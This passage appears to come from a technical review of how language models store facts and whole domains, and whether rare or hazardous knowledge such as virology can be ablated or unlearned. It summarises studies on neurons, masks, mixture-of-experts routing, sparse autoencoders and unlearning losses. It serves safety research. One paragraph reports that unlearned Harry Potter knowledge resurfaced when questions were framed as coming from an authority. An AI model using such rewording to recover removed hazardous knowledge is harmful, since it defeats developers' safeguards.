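Researchers have looked for facts in single neurons since at least 2022, when Dai and colleagues introduced "knowledge neurons". They used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to a model's answer, and looked for neurons that mattered across several wordings of the same fact. In the same year, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which disrupts the part of a prompt that names the subject, then restores internal activations one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where causal tracing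 appears to locate a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. Tracing may show where information about a fact passes through the model, which need not be where a developer can change it.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons tied to a whole entity rather than a single fact. For each of 200 popular entities, they found the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They then multiplied its activation by a negative number. For 131 of the 200, this damaged recall of facts about that entity without disrupting the model more generally. Suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama cut a measure of recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996.

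This effect is strikingly specific, but reversing a neuron's activation is more disruptive than ablating it, and the neuron may give access to facts the model stores elsewhere. The top neuron for Helen of Troy was also the top neuron for Troy. The effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families, and the experiment did not include obscure entities.

Single weights may separate facts better than neurons do. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) trained masks to remove small groups of related facts from GPT-2 while preserving other facts and general language ability. The masks covered only the upper half of the layers. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, so higher is worse. The figures below are averages over seven groups of facts in the smallest model.

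| Removed by the mask | Target facts (originally 162) | Other facts (originally 73) | Ordinary text (originally 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% of weights, chosen singly | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 4.7% of weights, chosen as whole neurons | +716 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

In this model, the target facts shared neurons with other facts, but the team could separate them in the weights. The same was true of features in the toy models of superposition.

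However, when Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search from different random starting points, any two masks shared only 3% to 4% of their weights. Removing three masks together suppressed the target facts about five times as much as removing one, but it also did more damage to other facts. Either the model stores the same fact in several places, or removing any of many different small sets of weights can disrupt its recall. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern among neurons, in which different sets can store the same fact while also helping to store others.

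### Which facts survive the loss of shared neurons

A model may also have neurons that serve a whole type of fact. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother, in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each relation, they selected the 3,000 neurons whose outputs best distinguished prompts about it from prompts about other relations. That is about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model, counting each column of a weight matrix as a neuron. They then switched these neurons off and tested the models on facts about people, companies and places they had not used to select the neurons.

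Accuracy fell for most relations, but Llama-2 still recalled many facts. To find out why, Liu, Chen and colleagues counted how many documents mention both the subject and the answer of each fact. They used Dolma, an open corpus, because Llama-2's training text is not public. For each relation, they compared the average count for facts the model still recalled with the average for facts it no longer recalled.

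| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Relations compared | 12 | 11 |
| Relations in which surviving facts were more frequent | 9 | 9 |
| Exceptions | 3 | 2 |
| *p*-value across relations | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The larger model has one relation fewer because it had no facts left that link landmarks to countries. The trend is fairly consistent, but it reaches the usual 5% threshold in only one model. The two models share test facts and training data, so their results don't count as two independent confirmations. Because these are averages, a few very common facts could determine a relation's result.

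*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* reports that switching off 3,000 neurons affects some relations more than others, and that the number of relevant neurons varies by relation. In the smaller model, switching off just 50 neurons lowered accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were switched off. Some of the benchmark's categories also don't match how the model organises facts. Switching off neurons worked much better for the link between cars and their makers than for the broader category of products and companies.

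If the trend is real, rare facts rely more than common ones on neurons that serve many facts of the same kind. That would support the sharing argument and fits the earlier suggestion that a model recalls an obscure birthplace with its general mechanism for birthplaces. The neurons also work in combination. The smaller model could still recall 103 of the test facts without the top 1,000 neurons, but not without all 3,000. When the team switched off only the other 2,000, the model failed on just 25 of those 103 facts.

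A simpler explanation is that a model learns rare facts less firmly, so any serious damage breaks them first. When Merullo and colleagues removed very different components, the ones that few inputs use, the rarest type of fact also suffered most. Switching off 3,000 random neurons hardly affected accuracy in Llama-2, so it can't serve as a comparison. A fairer test would cause the same number of failures with random damage and check whether rare facts still failed more often.

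### One fact in several kinds of task

A model may answer an open question about a fact correctly and still get the same fact wrong in a multiple-choice test. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether it uses the same parameters for both. They first followed 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using six formats that included completing a sentence, answering an open question and judging whether a statement is true. If every format drew on a single store, a fact that the model could recall in one format should also be available in any other format it could handle. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model could not recall the fact in the other format by the expected point in training. Some of these failures may reflect limited skill with the format, because the researchers counted the model as able to handle a format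 once it reliably answered a quarter of the facts.

They then searched four finished models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that served one fact in one format. Ablating a set had to impair recall of that fact in that format, but not recall of the same fact in other formats or of other facts in the same format. When meaningless letters replaced the subject's name in the prompt, restoring the set's normal activations also had to bring back the answer. This restoration test is a weaker test of sufficiency than the one defined earlier, because all the model's other specialised units stay on.

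The search found such sets of neurons. For countries' official languages in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, ablating the neurons lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and changed other results by at most 8%. Restoring their activations recovered at least 69% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. The main experiment did not allow the sets for different formats to overlap. Without this rule, the sets for two formats still shared only about 5% of their neurons.

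That is good evidence that what a model needs to recall a fact depends partly on the task. It is weaker evidence that the formats have entirely separate stores, because the search penalised damage to other formats, which favoured masks without shared parameters. The low overlap is also hard to interpret because Bayazit and colleagues found little overlap even between masks for the same facts in the same format. Elhelo and colleagues do not establish how many interchangeable sets a single fact has.

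Even so, a developer who removes a fact using one type of question should test it with others. A cut that lowers a model's score on WMDP's multiple-choice questions might leave the model able to explain the same material in its own words. Step-by-step reasoning can also reduce the effect of a cut. When a Gemma model was asked which country a landmark is in, ablating the set for the question format being used lowered its accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first.

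These ablation experiments included only facts that the models answered reliably in every format, so rare facts may behave differently. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that the separate encodings may come from the different formats in which a fact appears during training. If so, a fact that appears in only three documents might have a single encoding, and removing it would require ablating neurons in fewer places. But if the fact also depends heavily on neurons used for every fact of its kind, as the Llama-2 results suggest, ablating those neurons would remove other facts as well.

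## Whether ordinary training gives a whole domain its own units

A domain could have units of its own even if none of its facts do. For example, neurons that help with every virology question would be ideal for deleting the whole subject, though no use for deleting a single fact about Ebola. *Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrast of this kind. When a single fact was reworded several times, existing search methods picked components that overlapped by at most 37%. A search for neurons that mattered across a whole set of school maths problems gave an overlap of 96%. But averaging over many problems makes any such list more stable, and a stable list can include neurons that every subject needs.

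Many current models have parts that a domain could, in principle, take over. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. A router, usually a single matrix, multiplies the token's internal state *x* to give each expert a score. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) *Eᵢ*(*x*)

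where *Eᵢ* is a chosen expert and *gᵢ* is its routing weight, which comes from its score. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Nobody assigns subjects to them. If training happened to give virology an expert, a developer could simply delete it.

### Experts for tokens or for topics

Early studies disagreed about whether experts specialise by token or by domain. Zoph and colleagues reported in 2022 that experts specialised in kinds of token, such as punctuation or proper names. In 2024, Xue and colleagues found that the router in their model OpenMoE sent a given token to mostly the same experts regardless of context. An analysis of another open model, OLMoE, found that text from different domains was routed to clearly different experts.

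Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" in everyday text and in programming text. The first layer sent the word to mostly the same experts in both cases, but the experts increasingly differed in later layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE's routers ignored context because that model had too little training.

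Models also differ in how well a token alone predicts which experts will process it. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) scored these predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, and they reached 0.56 for OLMoE but only 0.30 for gpt-oss-20b, so context matters more in gpt-oss-20b. Yet most of that model's experts don't seem to specialize by subject. In a test on about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub, PubMed and legal text, a few experts received a much larger share of one source than the sample contained, but most received each source at or below its rate in the whole sample.

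They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal state into features that people can often interpret, to examine what the experts respond to. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its use and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert had a single topic, its features would all fall into one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6. The average for gpt-oss-20b was 11.3, so its experts are, on average, about a third of the way from a random mixture to a single topic.

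*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts as much narrower, each performing a specific task such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The two accounts may differ because Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert from text on which it was highly active, which would make an expert with several functions appear to have one.

Wang and colleagues give a reason to think a virology expert is unlikely. The router is a matrix, so tokens with similar internal states must get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. A sentence about how a virus enters cells presumably produces states close to those of other sentences about cells. For the router to separate them, the model would first have to represent virology very differently from the rest of biology.

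### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

A domain could still have its own neurons within experts that it shares. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this in six models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to a sample of text:

importance of neuron *i* = √(Σ (*p* *aᵢ*)²) × |*vᵢ*|

Here *p* is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, *aᵢ* is the neuron's activation and *vᵢ* is the list of its output weights. The sum runs over all tokens in the sample. The samples covered chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as both running text and multiple-choice questions. They also covered code.

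When Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of them, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%, compared with 6.25% by chance. Differences in vocabulary explain only part of this gap. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in every sample, 74% to 91% of the gap remained, so the models use different neurons for the same token in different subjects.

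These sets are far from exclusive. Only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were missing from the top sets of all eight other groups. (That understates the separation between subjects a little, because medical questions and medical articles count as different groups.)

Ablation showed that the neurons are necessary. Removing the top 10% of neurons for code cut scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in every model, while removing a random 10% never lowered any test score by more than 16 points. The effect was weaker for medicine, the closest of these subjects to virology. Removing the medical neurons lowered scores on a test of biomedical research questions by 5 to 38 points in five models. The sixth model's score rose because it had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions before the removal, but not after.

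Zhou and colleagues scored each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had deleted, so they did not test whether the damage was specific to that domain. A model that can no longer write code may also have lost many other abilities, which seems likely when most of the deleted neurons also rank highly for other kinds of text. The sizes of the neuron sets don't show how much of the network each domain needs either, because the method always selects the top 10%.

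Which neurons are important also changes a great deal during training. For a fixed sample of text, the importance ranking of OLMoE's neurons early in pretraining had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking at the end. Neurons often changed rank even when the routing of tokens to experts barely changed. This makes it harder to believe the dedication argument's assumption that later training preserves what the model learned from rare material. Training keeps providing examples of a common subject while the neurons change roles, but it might go thousands of steps without an example of a rare one.

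### Domains too small to fill an expert

Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, because otherwise a few experts process nearly all of them and the rest learn little. They often use a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use. This penalty is a particular problem for small domains.

With 256 experts and eight per token, perfect balance gives each expert 8/256, or 3.1%, of all tokens. If virology made up 0.1% of the text and every virology token went to the same expert, virology would account for 0.1/3.1, or about 3%, of that expert's tokens, and the other 97% would have to come from other domains. An expert reserved for virology would be almost idle, so the balancing penalty would push other tokens into it. Real balancing is looser, but a domain still needs a share of about 3% to fill one expert. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) avoids this conflict by giving every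 domain in its training mix an equal share, which is convenient for studying specialisation but removes the rare domains.

The amount of text over which training measures the balance matters too. OLMoE's batches hold about 4 million tokens, so a domain that makes up 0.1% of the text would supply about 4,000 of them. If the balance only has to hold over the whole batch, those 4,000 tokens can all go to the same few experts. If it has to hold over a small group of documents, and one of them is a long virology paper, the router has to spread that paper across many experts. Lasy and colleagues argue that this is one reason experts end up with unrelated topics. The other is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, as in the toy models.

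Wang and colleagues derive a similar effect mathematically. They write the internal state of token *i* as

*hᵢ* = *μ* + *ξᵢ*

where *μ* is what all the tokens in a batch have in common and *ξᵢ* is what distinguishes each one. In their simplified model, a router that balances its load well must give every expert nearly the same score for *μ*, so *μ* has no influence on the choice of expert. In a small batch drawn from one subject, *μ* would include the subject itself. The router would then learn to ignore exactly the information it needs to specialise by topic. This may explain a finding by Qiu and colleagues (2025) that models balanced over small batches used the same experts for every topic.

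None of these studies measured routing for a domain as small as virology. The closest figure comes from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into added experts. They first copied the eight experts in each layer that the router most favoured for hazardous text relative to general text. Before any further training, the copies received 17% to 27% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text, where eight average experts would get 3% to 6%. The copies were still competing with the originals, so the router's preference was probably stronger than these figures suggest. But the model also relies heavily on the original experts for other text, since Jin and colleagues weakened them instead of switching them off to avoid severely damaging general ability.

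### Why rare concepts go missing from sparse autoencoders

Directions might separate a rare domain better than neurons or experts do, and sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding them. An autoencoder turns the internal state *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the state from it:

*z* = TopK(*W*(enc)(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x′* = *W*(dec)*z* + *b*

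TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The terms *b* and *c* are adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error |*x* − *x′*|². Each column of *W*(dec) is the direction of one feature.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that the more often a concept occurs in the training data, the more likely the autoencoder is to have a feature for it. The lack of a feature for a rare concept doesn't show that the model has no separate direction for it, since Claude could name all the boroughs of London even though the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them.

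The autoencoder has limited capacity, and its loss is an average over tokens. A feature that is active on a fraction *p* of tokens and contributes a vector of length *s* lowers that average by roughly *ps*². A concept that is a thousand times rarer than another would therefore need a vector about 32 times as long to lower the loss by the same amount. The autoencoder is also trained on much less text than the model. A concept that appears once in every 10 million tokens would appear a million times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, but only 100 times in an autoencoder's training set of a billion. A missing feature may therefore mean only that the autoencoder was too small or was trained on too little text. The autoencoder might also have represented the concept with a combination of more general features.

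Finding a feature for a rare concept would not show that it has dedicated capacity either, because other features can overlap with its direction.

### Languages with little training text

Languages provide a natural experiment, because a model's training data may contain thousands of times more English than some other language. Wang and colleagues report that two 2026 studies, one by Chen and colleagues and the other by Bandarkar and colleagues, used routing patterns to find experts associated with particular languages, then improved models' performance in languages with little training text. Some experts must therefore matter more than others for those languages, although they may also serve other languages.

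Zhou and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison for Chinese. The Qwen models they tested handle Chinese well, but OLMoE was trained almost entirely on English text and scores only about 37% on two Chinese exams with four options per question. At the 6.25% level, OLMoE's top neurons for Chinese running text and for Chinese exam questions overlapped by 61%, the most of any two groups in that model. In the other five models, the two medical groups overlapped most, by 41% to 52%.

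The model that is weakest in Chinese seems to have the most uniform set of Chinese neurons. These could be dedicated capacity for a rare domain, but the model may also be so weak in Chinese that it does little more than recognise the script, which it would do in the same way for an essay and an exam. Ablating these neurons lowered OLMoE's exam scores to chance, but nobody checked whether its English also got worse.

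Even a clear result for languages might not carry over to virology. Chinese characters are very unlike English text, while a virology paper in English shares most of its words with other papers. The tests of OLMo in 12 languages also suggested that a model can recall a rare Arabic fact with the help of its English counterpart, so a language may have its own neurons for reading and writing but few for facts.

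### Neurons for broad kinds of thinking

The best evidence that ordinary training can separate domains comes from much broader ones. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Their six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, were ordinary ones without experts. Each task came in pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by

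(*a*(original) − *a*(alternative)) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the answer depends on that neuron's activation *a*. The top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

A neuron that is equally active on both problems scores zero under this formula, even if the model needs it. The formula can therefore miss neurons that all tasks share, which makes the domains look more separate. The ablations are stronger evidence. Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative problem, then tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

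| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the activations to zero gave similar results. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this one tests specificity, and the neurons for language and formal reasoning show good specificity.

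Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes the separation. Predicting the end of a detective novel can take grammar, logic and a sense of people's motives all at once, and these would disrupt one another if they used the same neurons. The pressure to separate is much weaker for a rare domain because, as in the two-feature example, rarely active features can share capacity with unrelated ones with almost no interference. Virology occurs together with the rest of biology, which creates some pressure to keep the two apart, but only on the small share of tokens that involve virology.

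The four domains also need different kinds of computation, whereas virology and medicine differ mainly in their facts. A model can answer questions about virology and medicine by reading similar sentences and recalling similar details.

A model's skill at a task seems to matter as well. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an old, small model that could not do the reasoning tasks. It had separate neurons for language, but not for each of the three kinds of reasoning. If subjects behave the same way, separate virology neurons could appear only in models that know virology well.

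## Whether rare knowledge is easier to unlearn

Unlearning methods train a finished model further, and the gradient determines which weights change. Unlike ablation, they don't require finding a domain's units first. If a model stored rare knowledge in dedicated capacity, these methods should be able to remove it with little effect on anything else, so their results are indirect evidence of how the model stores that knowledge.

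### What unlearning methods optimise

A developer supplies a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which contains material the model should keep. Most methods then minimise a combined objective:

*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain)

Each term is an average over its own set. *L*(retain) is usually the ordinary prediction loss, and *α* sets its weight. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) compared three choices for *L*(forget).

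Gradient ascent uses log *p* as its loss, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the answer less likely. Because log *p* has no minimum, training can keep damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the answer.

SimNPO, the preference loss that also appeared in the *LACUNA* experiments, adapts a method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another, but uses only the unwanted answer. If *s* is that answer's average log probability per token, then

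*L*(forget) = (2/*β*) log(1 + *e*^(*βs* + *γ*))

where *β* and *γ* are settings. The push against the answer weakens as *s* falls. With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0, it has almost vanished by *s* = −10. With *β* = 0.1, it still has about half its initial strength there, so SimNPO should then behave much like gradient ascent.

Refusal training uses the ordinary loss on the reply "I don't know". It makes the refusal more likely without directly penalising the right answer.

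The formulas suggest that frequent facts, which a model knows better, should be harder to unlearn with gradient ascent and SimNPO, wherever the model stores them. For a one-token answer, gradient ascent lowers the answer's raw score, which the model converts into a probability *p*, at a rate proportional to 1 − *p*. That factor is 0.4 when *p* is 0.6 but only 0.001 when *p* is 0.999, so the score initially falls 400 times more slowly for the better-known fact. SimNPO has the same factor. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients, which would offset part of the difference. In refusal training, the corresponding factor depends on the probability of the refusal, so it starts close to 1 for every fact.

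### Invented biographies at two frequencies

Krishnan and colleagues first trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, in varying words. For half of the people, the training text also included questions and answers, which taught the models to answer questions about everyone else. By the end, they scored about 80% on questions about the frequent group and about the same on the infrequent one. (The scores measure word overlap with the right answer.)

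The team then trained the models to unlearn one of these two groups at a time, using only questions and answers. They tested the models on the same questions and had them complete sentences from the biographies. When they used gradient ascent to remove employers from the smallest model, the question score fell below 20% for both groups, but the frequent group kept about 20 points more of its biography-completion score than the other group. The pattern was the same with SimNPO and in the larger models.

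Refusal training was the exception. The models learned to reply "I don't know", but their biography-completion score stayed at or above 98% for both groups. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorised the new reply, which had not appeared in the training text. That fits the formula, which has no term that directly penalises the stored fact.

For both groups, unlearning also hurt performance on people in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Question-answering scores fell by about 25%, and biography completion fell by about 10%. The method seems to have damaged the models' general ability to answer questions more than their knowledge of particular people.

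Larger models lost the ability to answer the questions while keeping more of the biographies. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure gets harder as models grow. However, when unlearning the two larger models, they used less than half the learning rate and put somewhat more weight on the retain set. Both choices would tend to preserve knowledge, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

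### Real facts in OLMo

For the second part, the team used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and counted how often a fact's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the model's training text. They sorted three sets of facts into low-, medium- and high-count groups, then had the model unlearn about 100 facts from the low or high group, using the medium group as the retain set.

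| Facts | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries and territories | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed questions from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

For the same loss of general ability, the low-count facts became harder to recall than the high-count ones. The model sometimes also stopped answering paraphrased questions about high-count facts correctly. When asked whether the correct answer was true or false, however, it still judged it true, with a score that never fell below 99%. As described, that test used only correct answers, so a model that generally tended to say "true" would also have scored well.

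Most of the low-count facts are not very rare. Aruba's capital is in the low group, yet its name appears near "Aruba" 44,341 times. Even the low-count books have a median count above 108 documents, the threshold that best separated known from unknown English facts in the tests of OLMo in 12 languages. The experiment therefore mostly compares well-known facts with extremely well-known ones. At least one capital in the low group has a count of 1, but Krishnan and colleagues don't report separate results for such rare facts.

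### Mixed results on newer models

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Anatomy of Unlearning* on newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked facts by how many pages across Wikipedia's sites link to the entities involved, then took the least popular 5% and the most popular 5% of facts about cities. They kept only facts that Llama-3.1-8B could already recall reasonably well. They also made a second version of each model by fine-tuning it on all the facts first.

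The table gives accuracy, as scored by another language model, before and after unlearning at one learning rate. The ranges cover three methods: plain gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a retain set, and NPO, which SimNPO simplifies.

| Model | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.58 → 0.35–0.37 | 0.92 → 0.79–0.82 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the facts | 0.77 → 0.51–0.57 | 0.86 → 0.25–0.28 |
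| Gemma, original | 0.21 → 0.15–0.37 | 0.56 → 0.15–0.52 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on the facts | 0.77 → 0.32–0.33 | 0.91 → 0.19–0.89 |

Only the original Llama clearly fits Krishnan and colleagues' rule. In the fine-tuned Llama, unlearning damaged popular facts far more than rare ones. The fine-tuned Gemma fits the rule under two of the three methods, but the third, plain gradient ascent, nearly erased its knowledge of popular facts.

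Borisiuk and colleagues still conclude that popular facts are harder to erase, because in fine-tuned models they resist unlearning at low learning rates, and removing them does more damage at high ones. In the fine-tuned Llama, accuracy on the retained facts fell from 0.86 to between 0.56 and 0.68 after the team unlearned popular facts, but stayed above 0.82 after they unlearned rare ones. Unlearning popular facts may therefore do more harm to retained knowledge, even when the popular facts disappear faster.

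The original Llama's answers about popular facts scored higher on word overlap during unlearning, which the team interpreted as relearning. But the accuracy scores fell, so the model may only have changed its phrasing. The probability rankings support more clearly the rule that rare facts are easier to unlearn. In the same model, gradient ascent moved the right answer from an average rank of 9th to 230th for rare facts, but only from 34th to 42nd for popular ones.

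### Rare facts may be weaker from the start

A fact that is easy to unlearn may have dedicated capacity, or the model may never have learned it firmly. Before unlearning, the original Llama's accuracy was 0.58 on rare facts and 0.92 on popular ones, even though the facts had been filtered for those it could recall. Krishnan and colleagues plot OLMo's scores relative to their starting values, so the plot would not show a similar gap.

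Their invented biographies are a better test, because the models scored almost equally on both groups before unlearning. But a score near its ceiling doesn't measure how firmly a model has learned something. A model can answer correctly whether it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.999, and gradient ascent would affect the two cases very differently. None of these studies matched rare and frequent facts on that probability before unlearning, which would be a fairer experiment.

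Rare knowledge is also fragile when nobody is trying to remove it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a 2026 study of continued pretraining, found that models learned little about infrequent entities and soon lost what they had learned. *ShadowBench* (2026) found that models' knowledge of obscure entities tends to be fragmented and to depend on seeing the entity's name. Weak learning could explain both results, as well as the frequency effect in unlearning, even if rare knowledge has no dedicated capacity.

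### Low scores without erasure

The invented biographies also show why a low score is poor evidence of erasure. The models failed the questions they had trained on but could still complete many of the sentences that contained the answers. For the frequent group, much of the apparent unlearning was therefore suppression. The models did about as badly on questions about the infrequent group but lost more of its biographies, which is better evidence of removal. However, neither test involved further training to try to recover the knowledge.

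Rewording a question can recover an answer after unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text. The model then answered 16% of direct questions correctly. It answered 33% correctly when the questions were worded as if they came from an authority, such as an official at Hogwarts.

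Experiments that plant facts by fine-tuning may also make unlearning look easier than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that process images and text. The models had learned the real ones in pretraining and the invented ones in fine-tuning, and unlearning removed the invented ones much faster. Fine-tuned facts are relatively isolated, and unlearning may remove them just by reversing the fine-tuning.

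### Random strings and ordinary sentences

Exposure count and atypicality can have opposite effects, so an experiment needs to vary them separately. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) did so in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, using an English-German translation model with 220 million parameters. They added ordinary sentence pairs (in-distribution) and random strings of ten letters and digits (out-of-distribution) to about 4.6 million training examples. For each kind, one set of 512 examples appeared once, another ten times and a third 100 times.

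They then applied gradient ascent to one set at a time, with no retain set. To measure what remained, they compared the model's loss on a forgotten example, *x*, with its loss on *n* similar examples it had never seen, *rⱼ*:

*g* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ loss(*x*) / (loss(*x*) + loss(*rⱼ*))

If *x* is no more familiar than the unseen examples, *g* is about 1/2. A lower value means *x* is still unusually predictable to the model. Generalized exposure is the logarithm of the ratio of *g* in a model that never saw *x* to *g* in the unlearned model, so it is zero when the two match.

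The random strings took more steps to unlearn than ordinary sentences. After 16 steps, which cover a whole set once, they were still about twice as familiar as unseen strings, but the model's translations hardly got worse. Ordinary sentences quickly reached the lowest exposure, and translation quality also fell, even when the sentences had appeared as often as the strings.

Unlearning probably damaged translation because it spread to similar sentences. When Baluta and colleagues unlearned sentences that had appeared 100 times in training, the model's memorization of similar sentences that had appeared only once also weakened. Results for similar sentences from outside the training data hardly changed. Unlearning some of the random strings had much less effect on the others.

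This result supports the earlier finding that memorised random strings are easier to ablate than repeated stories. It also avoids a weakness of that experiment, where the repeated stories were a large part of the training text. Here, even a set repeated 100 times made up only about 1% of the training examples, and a model trained without the added text translated about as well. The damage therefore came from the unlearning method, not from the loss of useful examples. Baluta and colleagues suggest that a retain set might have prevented some of the damage.

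Some theory suggests that rare data can be harder to unlearn. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which deleting out-of-distribution data can be harder than retraining the model in some settings, while simple methods work well for in-distribution data. In this kind of theory, the unlearned model must be nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. One more ordinary sentence changes a model little, so there is little to undo, but an unusual example can leave a distinctive trace. Removing random strings can therefore take more unlearning and still damage the model less.

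### Entanglement and memorisation as predictors

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, looked for properties that predict difficulty in image classifiers. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set:

score = (1 − *d*(forget)) × (1 − *d*(retain)) × (1 − *d*(test))

where each *d* is the difference in accuracy between the two models on that set of images. A perfect match scores 1.

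One predictor was entanglement, which is how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the model's internal states. It is calculated by dividing the spread of the images within the two sets by the distance between the sets' averages. With forget sets of 3,000 images, every method scored worse when entanglement was high. Methods that teach the model wrong labels did especially badly, probably because a wrong label for one image also affects images the model represents similarly.

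The other predictor was memorisation in Feldman's sense, which is how much including an example in training changes the model's chance of getting it right. Most methods did worse on highly memorised images. For the least memorised images, even leaving the model unchanged worked well, because a retrained model would classify them correctly anyway. But the two relabelling methods did better on highly memorised images, which the retrained model also tends to get wrong.

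Zhao and colleagues define success differently from Krishnan and colleagues, so their results need not conflict, even though highly memorised images are usually atypical. Zhao and colleagues want to remove the influence of particular examples, and a model can keep any knowledge it would have gained from other data. Krishnan and colleagues want the model to lose the fact itself, which is also the aim of someone removing hazardous knowledge. If the example to be removed were one of a million pages that name the capital of France, the first aim would be met without any change to the model, which would still know the capital.

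Zhao and colleagues found fairly high overlap in all their memorisation groups, including the highest, so atypical images were not less entangled either. An oddly posed or mislabelled frog still resembles other frogs, whereas a random string resembles hardly anything else in the training text. An example that is unusual for its kind is therefore not necessarily easy to separate.

Their remedy was to treat parts of a forget set differently. On one set of photographs, four methods scored 0.73 to 0.85 when applied to a mixed forget set all at once, and 0.88 to 0.94 when applied in turn to images with low, medium and high memorisation. Choosing the best method for each part raised the score to 0.97. A virology corpus is mixed in a similar way, but leaving its least memorised part untouched would leave the corpus's best-known facts in the model.

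Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, proposes predicting unlearning difficulty from the paths through a model that produce an answer. Cases that were easy to unlearn tended to use short paths in the early and middle layers, while hard ones tended to use longer paths that reached the late layers. If that holds generally, two facts that appear equally often in training could differ greatly in how hard they are to unlearn.

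### From separate facts to a whole domain

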